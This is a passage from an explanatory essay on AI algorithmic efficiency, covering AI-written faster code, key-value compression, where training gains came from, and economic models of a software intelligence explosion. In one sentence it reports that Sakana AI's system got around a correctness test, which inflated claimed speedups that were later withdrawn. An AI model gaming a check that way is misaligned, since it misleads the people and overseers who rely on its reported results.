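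None of the lower bounds rules out methods like DeepSeek's, because the bounds concern the worst input, and developers can train a model to work well on ordinary texts with only a selection of tokens. Haverbeck and colleagues conclude that fast methods have to exploit structure in the data, as the successful ones do. The matching upper bound has also had little bearing on practice. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues found in *Support Basis* that real models rarely satisfy the limit on entries that Alman and Song's fast algorithm requires.

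### Faster code written by AI

AI systems have also reduced the computing resources AI needs by rewriting low-level code. The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that found a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices. In May 2025, DeepMind reported four uses of it inside Google.

The largest saving came from scheduling. A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while its processors are still idle, which leaves capacity that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The formula had been in use for more than a year when DeepMind published the result.

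AlphaEvolve improved how a program used to train Google's Gemini models divides large matrices into blocks that suit the chip. This made the matrix routine 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, the routine must have accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. DeepMind says the work took days, while its engineers would have needed months. AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention 32.5 percent faster by changing compiler-generated instructions, and simplified a circuit design for a future Google chip.

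A 2026 experiment at NVIDIA shows that code experts have already tuned can still be made faster. An AI agent worked without supervision for seven days on attention code for the company's B200 chip. Its program was up to 3.5 percent faster than NVIDIA's library and up to 10.5 percent faster than FlashAttention-4, the latest version by Dao and colleagues. The agent needed another half hour to adapt the program to attention heads that share keys.

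These gains are small, but they reach systems in use within weeks or months. An agent can time each variant in seconds and compare its output with the old code's, so it needs no proof. But the comparison has to be sound. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made some chip routines 10 to 100 times faster, then had to withdraw some of these claims because the system had found a way around the correctness test.

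### Compressing keys and values

TurboQuant, a theoretical method that Amir Zandieh and colleagues at Google published in April 2025, has a direct use in AI. It stores each number in the keys and values with about 3 bits instead of 16.

Rounding numbers that coarsely works badly if one entry of a vector is much larger than the rest. TurboQuant therefore first applies the same random rotation to every vector. For example, a rotation can turn (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5). Rotation preserves the vectors' lengths, and it preserves their scores with each other as long as the queries are rotated too. After a random rotation, the entries of a long vector follow almost the same bell curve whatever the original vector was. The program can therefore use one fixed list of rounding levels, calculated from that curve without examining the data. Rounding also distorts scores systematically, so a second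 step stores one more bit per entry about the remaining error, which the program uses to make the scores correct on average.

Zandieh and colleagues proved that with b bits per entry, the mean squared error of the first step is at most about 2.7 · 4^(−b) for vectors of length 1. They also proved that no method can go below 4^(−b) on its worst input. In tests on language models, quality was unchanged at 3.5 bits and slightly lower at 2.5. At 3.5 bits, the 43 gigabytes of keys and values in the Llama example shrink to 9.4, and fetching them takes 3 milliseconds instead of 13.

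Google reported in a March 2026 blog post that TurboQuant computed scores up to eight times faster on an H100. The baseline used 32-bit keys, although most systems already store keys in 16 bits or fewer, and computing scores is only part of the work. The developers of RaBitQ, an earlier method that also starts with a random rotation, objected that Google had tested their method under worse conditions than its own. Nevertheless, other programmers had versions of TurboQuant running on open models within days of the post, about eleven months after the paper came out.

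TurboQuant is more like the fast Fourier transform than like the new satisfiability algorithms, because it is short, has a small constant factor, and relieves a shortage that users already had. The theory also shows that further gains of this kind would be small. Each additional bit divides the squared error by four, so a perfect method would save at most 0.7 bits per entry for the same guaranteed error.

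## What has made AI training more efficient

TurboQuant and FlashAttention reduce the resources needed to run a given model. Researchers have saved far more computation by changing the model itself, or how it learns, so that it needs less training to reach the same ability.

### How to measure a gain

An algorithmic efficiency gain is the computation the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the computation the new method needs. In training, performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss at each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

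Few people can afford to retrain old models at full size, so most estimates come from historical records. The research group Epoch AI collected these estimates in a 2026 review. Some researchers look for models that reached the same score with less and less training computation, while others fit a statistical model to computation, scores and dates. Their central estimates of the annual efficiency gain run from 3-fold to about 20-fold. The review's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. These figures rest on little data. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training computation, which would be a 240-million-fold gain per year if treated as a trend.

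Prices are easier to observe. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals catch up.

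The price of using a model can fall while training gets less efficient, because it also depends on chips, profit margins and the code that runs the model. According to a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, the best model size for 10²² operations of training is 5.2 billion weights, but a model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.4 times as much text. The smaller model takes about 20 percent more computation to train, but half as much to generate each token of an answer.

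Even the fall in prices depends on how it is measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10 percent a year. After adjusting for quality, prices roughly halved each year, far short of a 13-fold fall. Part of the difference is probably that Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, and many buyers don't use the cheapest option. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length increased token use faster than token prices fell.

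So the 13-fold figure is a poor guide to how quickly researchers find better training methods. To learn where training gains come from, researchers have to test the parts of those methods separately.

### Two changes behind most of the gain

According to an often-cited estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct this total from the individual gains behind it.

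They began with ablations, which means removing one improvement from a model, training it again and measuring how much more computation it needs. They tested activation functions, normalisation, ways of encoding token positions, learning rate schedules, and optimisers (the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights). Most of these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Going from an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, to a modern transformer reduced the computation small models needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. Including generous published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to 76, far below 22,000.

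Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, on the same collection of web text. For each kind they fitted the formula

loss − 1.9 = A · C^(−α),

where C is the training computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α came out at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. To halve the avoidable loss, an LSTM therefore needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much computation, and a transformer about 1,700 times.

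As with two algorithms whose running times have different exponents, this produces a crossover size. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's gain grows as its own training computation raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9 for transformers trained with about 10¹⁵ operations and 29 at about 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating gives a gain of 77 at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. The fitted curves meet near 10¹³ operations, which an H100 could do in a hundredth of a second. That is below the range of the fit, so the exact crossover is unreliable, but it is clearly tiny, which means the transformer has the better exponent of a theoretical breakthrough without the enormous constant factor.

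The other large change was in how to divide computation between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, a developer would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and text should grow about equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla this way.

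Switching to Hoffmann's rule affects efficiency differently from the move to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain, assuming that Hoffmann's fitted curves are right. Efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 at 10¹⁷ operations, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Anyone who compared the two rules at 10¹⁹ operations, about three hours' work for one H100 at full speed, would therefore have seen no difference.

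The total efficiency gain, extrapolated to 2023 training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, is a factor of 3,360. The move from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, the switch to Hoffmann's rule 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one, the first two account for 88 percent of the total gain.

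The total is much less certain than it sounds. The extrapolation extends to more than 10,000 times the computation used in the largest experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, since few people have tried to scale one up. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more reliable, because it held in all these variations. However, it covers only the changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted, and a 6.5-fold difference from the older estimate remains.

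Their result also means that the yearly rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose developers build a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues assume doubles efficiency at every scale. Efficiency then grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, only because the models get larger, but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers. Much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore come from using one old invention, the transformer, at a larger scale.

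### What small experiments miss

Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago reached a similar view from tests on a scaled-down version of GPT-2. They sorted improvements by whether the literature showed benefits at every model size or only in large models, then tested several of them. The tested improvements that help at every size gave the combined gain of 3.5 mentioned earlier. The tested improvements that help only large models all changed the attention mechanism, and they did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse, according to the team's preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Josephson estimates that improvements of this kind account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain so far.

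That percentage is a rough estimate based on other people's results, and a test at one size cannot show how a benefit grows. The sorting may also mix up different kinds of benefit, since a test of training loss would not measure the memory savings of multi-query attention at any size. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured are better evidence.

Both studies imply that improvements are harder to find with limited computation. The chips that can do one training run of 10²⁵ operations can do a thousand runs of 10²² or a million of 10¹⁹. Small runs let researchers test far more ideas, but they favour ideas that help small models. An improvement like the transformer showed a clear gain early on, but one that helped only above 10²¹ operations would look harmful in every smaller run. Nobody knows how many such improvements researchers have discarded. The opposite mistake is also common.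 Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

Researchers can avoid some of this by testing an idea at several small sizes and extending the trend, as Hoffmann's team did. But small errors in the exponent can greatly change the result. Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made to transformers after 2017 as independent of scale, because the exponent is 0.093 with them and 0.089 without. If that small difference is real, the combined gain from these improvements grows from a factor of about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ operations to about 2 at the scale of 2023.

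AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would face the same trade-off. They could propose many more ideas and design better tests, but not run more large experiments. How much this would slow them down is in dispute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small.

### The part that came from data

Better training data may explain much of the progress that changes to model design do not. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a gain of 10-fold a year would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient. In its review, Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Drawing on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, it argues that most of the gain may come from data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the data heavily,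 choose the mixture carefully and generate text for the skills they want. The largest companies spend billions of dollars on data.

One of the review's examples is DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took 3 percent of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Imitation therefore greatly reduces the computation needed to reproduce an existing ability, but does less to create a new one.

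For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is well below most of the historical estimates.

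Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made large training runs possible, for instance by stopping the numbers in a network from exploding, and a small-scale comparison doesn't measure that benefit. Careful filtering of training data also helps small models most. A large model can tolerate a lot of mediocre text, and may do worse if filtering leaves so little that it has to train on the same text dozens of times. So the share of efficiency gains due to data may shrink with scale, while the share due to architecture grows.

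If better data accounts for a large share of the efficiency gains, that would be encouraging for automated research. An AI system could test many new data filters by training a small model on the data each one selects, although the gains would still need confirming at full scale.

All these experiments concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding correct answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that open models with the same pretraining loss still improve about half as fast as the best open models. A large part of recent progress is therefore outside what Gundlach and colleagues, or Patel and Han,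 set out to explain.

Progress in pretraining may have sped up as well. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that these losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. The losses alone don't show how much of the faster fall came from better methods and how much from more computation. One commenter, gw (2026), suspects in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once.

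### How much came from theory

None of these accounts separates gains that began with theory from gains that began with experiment, but the histories of five well-known techniques give some idea of the split.

**Attention** was a practical fix for early translation networks, which squeezed each sentence into one list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use information from every word instead. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer by keeping attention and dropping the rest of the older design, largely so that chips could process all the tokens at once. They chose the number of attention heads by testing, but used a short calculation to justify dividing each attention score by √d. A score is a sum of d products, so its typical size is √d if the entries are independent with a variance of 1. No theory predicted,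 however, that transformers would have a better exponent than LSTMs.

**Mixture of experts** sends each token through only a few of a model's many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The idea goes back to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues, who borrowed from statistics. When Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied it to large language models in 2017, they conjectured that a model could not learn which experts to choose unless it sent each token to at least two. In 2021, Google's Switch Transformer worked with only one expert per token.

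**Compute-optimal scaling** involves some mathematics. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula

loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

to the results of several hundred training runs. Calculus then gives the best N and D for a fixed product 6ND. But the numbers in the formula came from the experiments, and so did Kaplan's mistake. Later researchers traced it to models that were too small, an incomplete count of weights and an unsuitable schedule at the start of training. Better measurements corrected the rule, not a better proof.

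**μP**, short for maximal update parametrisation, came from a mathematical derivation. Greg Yang and Edward Hu asked how a network's starting weights and learning rate should change as its width d grows without limit. Each unit in a layer adds up d products of weights and inputs. At first the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √d. Starting weights of about 1/√d therefore keep the sum about the same size at any width. Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so their changes do not cancel, and the sum shifts by about d times the change in each weight. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. The learning rate for these layers should therefore shrink as 1/d, so if the width grows from 256 to 8,192, the learning rate should be divided by 32.

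With this rule, developers can find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one. Yang, Hu and their colleagues tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights by experimenting on one with 40 million. The tuning took 7 percent as much computation as training the large model, and the large model beat the published scores of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

**Muon** is an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others developed in late 2024, in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. An update to a table of weights usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in the rest, and Muon makes the pushes about equal. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had shown that this follows from measuring the size of an update by its greatest effect on any input. They also suggested computing such updates with an old iterative method that needs only matrix products, which Jordan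 then tuned by experiment. Each round of the tuned method replaces a push of strength s with 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, pushes that started at strengths 1 and 0.01 are both at about 0.7.

Muon's benefit may also shrink as models grow. Muon made the contest's training run about 1.35 times as fast, and the Chinese company Moonshot reported that larger models needed only about half as much computation to train with Muon as with Adam. But Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, who tuned the competing optimisers more carefully, found that the advantage of Muon and its relatives shrank from 1.4-fold at 100 million weights to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.

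| Technique | Origin | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Found by trial | Central to a gain of 352 at 2023 scale |
| Mixture of experts | Found by trial, from an idea in statistics | About 2-fold |
| Compute-optimal scaling | Found by trial, with a short derivation | 3.7-fold at 2023 scale |
| μP | Derived | Tuning for 7% of the cost of training |
| Muon | Guided by theory | 1.1- to 2-fold |

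On this evidence, theory accounts for a small share of the measured gain. The two changes that make up 88 percent of Gundlach and colleagues' total both came mainly from experiments, as did the improvements in data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to theory, because their account stops in 2023 and a method like μP mostly prevents failed experiments, a benefit that no measure of efficiency includes. The theory that did help was about neural networks and numerical methods. None of the five techniques came from a theorem that reduced how fast the work needed to solve a standard computational problem grows with its size, the kind of result AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026.

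### What a theory of deep learning could change

Past experience may be a poor guide if researchers have relied on trial and error only because they had no good theory. μP correctly calculated what would otherwise have required a search that took too much compute to run at full size. A broader theory might predict which architectures have better scaling exponents, and so find improvements that overtake existing methods only at scales small experiments can't reach. That would reduce the need for large experiments, which a fixed stock of chips limits.

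Theory might also show where much larger gains are possible. In 2022, Ben Sorscher and colleagues used a simplified network from statistical physics to study training on only the most useful examples. They found that error could then fall exponentially with the amount of data instead of as a power of it. The improvement was more modest in tests on real images, since it depends on knowing which examples are useful. Gundlach and colleagues add that most public text collections differ only moderately in how well they train a model.

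According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. A system that can prove hard theorems would help, but the difficulty so far has been finding the right assumptions. A theorem about matrix multiplication starts from an exact definition, whereas nobody has an exact description of the patterns in human text that a model learns. μP avoids this problem because the argument for it hardly depends on the data.

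Existing theories of scaling try to describe the data, and many treat it as the main cause of the exponent. Several experiments had supported this by finding nearly the same exponent for different architectures. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, the exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Those theories would have given a researcher in 2017 little reason to expect the largest gain on record.

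## How theory enters models of a software intelligence explosion

The main models of a software intelligence explosion represent AI software as a single quantity that research improves, whether researchers prove theorems, run experiments or clean data. To work out what automated theory would add, we therefore first need to know what makes that quantity grow.

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design still better ones, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much AI improves when AI systems work on improving it.

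He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The reaction grows by itself if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

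The argument that AI self-improvement would stall comes from computer science, where many problems need exponentially more computation for each further step in performance. If w units of work produce an improvement of ln w, a million units produce 13.8. Reinvesting those 13.8 units as work adds only about 0.00001 to the improvement, so the process soon stops. A more optimistic view takes as its model the world economy, where people have reinvested their gains for many decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. The argument for an explosion is that an AI could rewrite its own software without waiting for new chip factories, whereas people could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains.

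Yudkowsky proposed writing down explicit curves for these returns so that historical data could rule some out. Eth and Davidson try to do this for AI software with r.

### Why progress accelerates when r is above 1

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote out the feedback loop as an equation. Let A be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. (Smarter or faster researchers count as an equivalent number of extra ones.)

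Two effects pull in opposite directions. Doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of research, but by their median estimate only 1.23-fold, or 2^0.3. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and they have to share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Meanwhile, each doubling of A makes the next one about 1.19 times as hard, or 2^0.25, because the easy discoveries come first. With p = 0.3 for the first effect and β = 0.25 for the second,

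growth rate of A = c · A^(p − β),

where c is a constant. The returns to software research are r = p/β, which is 1.2 here. Since p is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A does, and each doubling takes 3.4 percent less time than the one before. If β were 0.5 instead, r would be 0.6 and each doubling would take 15 percent longer than the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is steadily exponential.

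There is a way to estimate r without knowing p and β separately, because it is also the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The best data, in Davidson and Houlden's view, are Epoch AI's figures for image recognition, which give 1.4. They then made a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
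| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Hardware would stay at the same scale | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting estimate of r comes directly from data on research effort. The adjustments multiply it by factors ranging from 0.56 to 2, and several are rough judgements, so Forethought uses a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6. That gives a probability of about 60 percent that r is above 1.

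*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum) reaches a similar position from the published estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates all give r a substantial chance of being above 1, but they are too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. Research effort is also hard to measure. A count of papers in one field misses ideas from other fields, which would include much of the mathematics behind methods like μP and Muon.

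### What the forecasts say

The Forethought forecast begins when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast would speed it up more, by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5, because it does not cause the same duplication of work. Multiplying the two factors gives a total speedup of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

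Software cannot improve forever, so the model also caps efficiency at between a million and 10¹⁶ times its starting level, and r falls steadily as software approaches that ceiling. The ceiling is largely guesswork. Part of the estimate comes from applying Hoffmann's rule for model size to the human brain. James Tillman, another Forethought researcher, doubts this approach in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). By Hoffmann's rule, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

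The model gives a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from software and hardware together. Software accounts for half of that pace in the model, so fitting three years of progress into one would take six years' worth of software improvements.

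With all the inputs at their medians, the first doubling of software takes 11 days instead of the recent three months. Doublings get slightly faster until about the seventh, which takes 10 days. Then r drops below 1 and progress slows. The first year has almost 24 doublings, which would have taken six years at the recent pace. The feedback loop only raises the pace from 8 times the recent one to about 9, and nearly all the speedup comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require a bigger jump, or a higher r and a distant ceiling.

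Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range much. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, separates two kinds of progress. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets it use the same computing power to do more of the tasks it can already do. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli finds that capability probably does but efficiency is borderline, and an explosion happens in 49 percent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether one happens. Faster algorithms would add to efficiency, so even a modest contribution from theory could matter if the true rate of efficiency progress is that close to the threshold.

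*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, drops the assumption that hardware is fixed. In its model, improvements in one research sector help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simulation that fully automates software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output becomes infinite (a singularity) within six years. Explosive growth is therefore possible in the model even if software research alone cannot sustain it. However, this process is different from one that runs on existing chips, and slower, and the model's calibration to recent AI trends is simple.

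### Adding theory to the calculation

None of these models has a separate term for theory, but one is easy to add. Suppose theory supplies a share s of the yearly growth in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale, and everything else supplies 1 − s. If automation multiplies the output of theory by k and leaves everything else alone, total growth becomes at most

1 − s + sk

times what it was. With s = 2 percent and k = 100, that is 0.98 + 2, or about 3 times the old rate.

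The 2 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured theory's share. The hundredfold increase is too, and the formula also assumes that a hundred times as many theorems yield a hundred times as much usable improvement. They probably would not. In the autumn of 2026, several papers improved the exponent of matrix multiplication, but a programmer would want only the best algorithm. Researchers also tend to start with the problems they expect to matter most. If usable results grow only as √k, a hundredfold increase in theorems gives ten times the improvement, and total growth rises to 0.98 + 0.2, or about 1.2 times the old rate. Forethought assumes an exponent of 0.6 for researchers working in parallel, which falls between these cases:

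| Theory's share s | All results usable | Usable results grow as k^0.6 | As √k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 2% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

(All for k = 100.)

If efficiency improves tenfold a year and theory accounts for 2 percent of that growth, theory reduces the computation needed by a factor of 10^0.02, or slightly under 5 percent a year. One or two results like speculative decoding or a better FlashAttention could plausibly supply that. If theory contributed a hundred times as much growth, it would have to provide a hundredfold saving every year. The move from LSTMs to transformers, the largest gain on record, brought a saving of about 352-fold at the scale of 2023. The √k case needs a saving of 1.6-fold a year, which is still a lot to expect from theorems but does not require a discovery as large as the transformer every year.

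A small source of growth can become the main one if it produces new savings year after year, because each new saving multiplies the earlier ones. This differs from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up a small part of a program can save only a small share of its total running time.

### Delays and one-off gains

The threefold increase would come after a delay, because someone has to turn each theorem into a program and put it to use, and developers may have to train a new model to benefit. If all this takes six months, growth in the first year averages twice the old rate instead of three times. Interior-point methods took five years to reach serious use, and a delay that long would leave no effect within a one-year explosion. AI programmers could shorten some of these delays.

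Delays can control the speed of a whole feedback loop, as they did in Fermi's nuclear pile. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, when short-lived fission products decayed. The immediate neutrons alone gave a multiplication factor of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so its growth depended on the delayed ones. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The dependence on delayed neutrons made the doubling time about 1,200 times longer.

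Ord (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, quickly approaches zero. If each generation takes a month, and the first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on, the total improvement after n months is 2^(n(n+1)/2). This is far faster than exponential growth and exceeds 10²³ after a year, but it is finite at every date. Economic models that treat improvement as continuous leave out this limit. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if r stayed at 1.2 forever and there were no ceiling, software would become infinitely good after 11 months.

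The limit still allows extremely rapid change, so it is not very reassuring by itself. Forethought tested a version of its model in which developers have to train new models from scratch in shorter and shorter runs, and the forecast of 60 and 20 percent hardly changed. Delays in turning theorems into programs would also matter less than slow training, because they would not hold up improvements found by experiment.

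A bigger problem for theory is that many of its gains can happen only once. An algorithm's running time cannot grow more slowly than the lower bound for the problem it solves, and known algorithms already reach that bound for matrix multiplication and many textbook problems.

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, growth depends only on the current level of software, so a one-off twofold gain moves AI one doubling further along the same path. At the recent pace, that saves three months. Just after full automation, it saves 11 days, and a tenfold gain would save about five weeks. Neither gain changes r, which depends only on p and β, so a single theorem that provides such a gain cannot turn slowing progress into an explosion.

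This may undervalue theory slightly. In the equation, every doubling makes the next one harder, but a faster algorithm for attention does not use up ideas for better training data. Such a gain would allow more automated researchers without making their work harder. A twofold gain would then speed up all later research 1.23-fold, and a tenfold gain would double its pace. The model also leaves out that more efficient AI would reduce the compute that some experiments need.

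### The compute bottleneck

Automated researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for their own thinking. If chips are scarce, a million more researchers may only produce a longer queue of ideas to test. Economists describe such limits with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution,

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K the computing power for experiments and L research labour. α is the weight on computing power, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. Both inputs are scaled to equal 1 today, so Y also equals 1.

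When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) · K. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, that ceiling is 2K, and unlimited research labour would only double the pace. Ten times as much labour would already multiply it by about 1.8.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
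| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | None |

Eth and Davidson's report and the later forecast both assumed ρ = 0. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had used a figure for US manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times its current pace.

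Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by buying far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can stand in for labour. They express this response as σ, the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so σ above 1 means there is no bottleneck.

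Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 using raw computing power. But researchers at the frontier may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which have grown enormously. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead, their estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

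The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions. If σ is above 1, an explosion is plausible if the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This matters most for the second estimate, where it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

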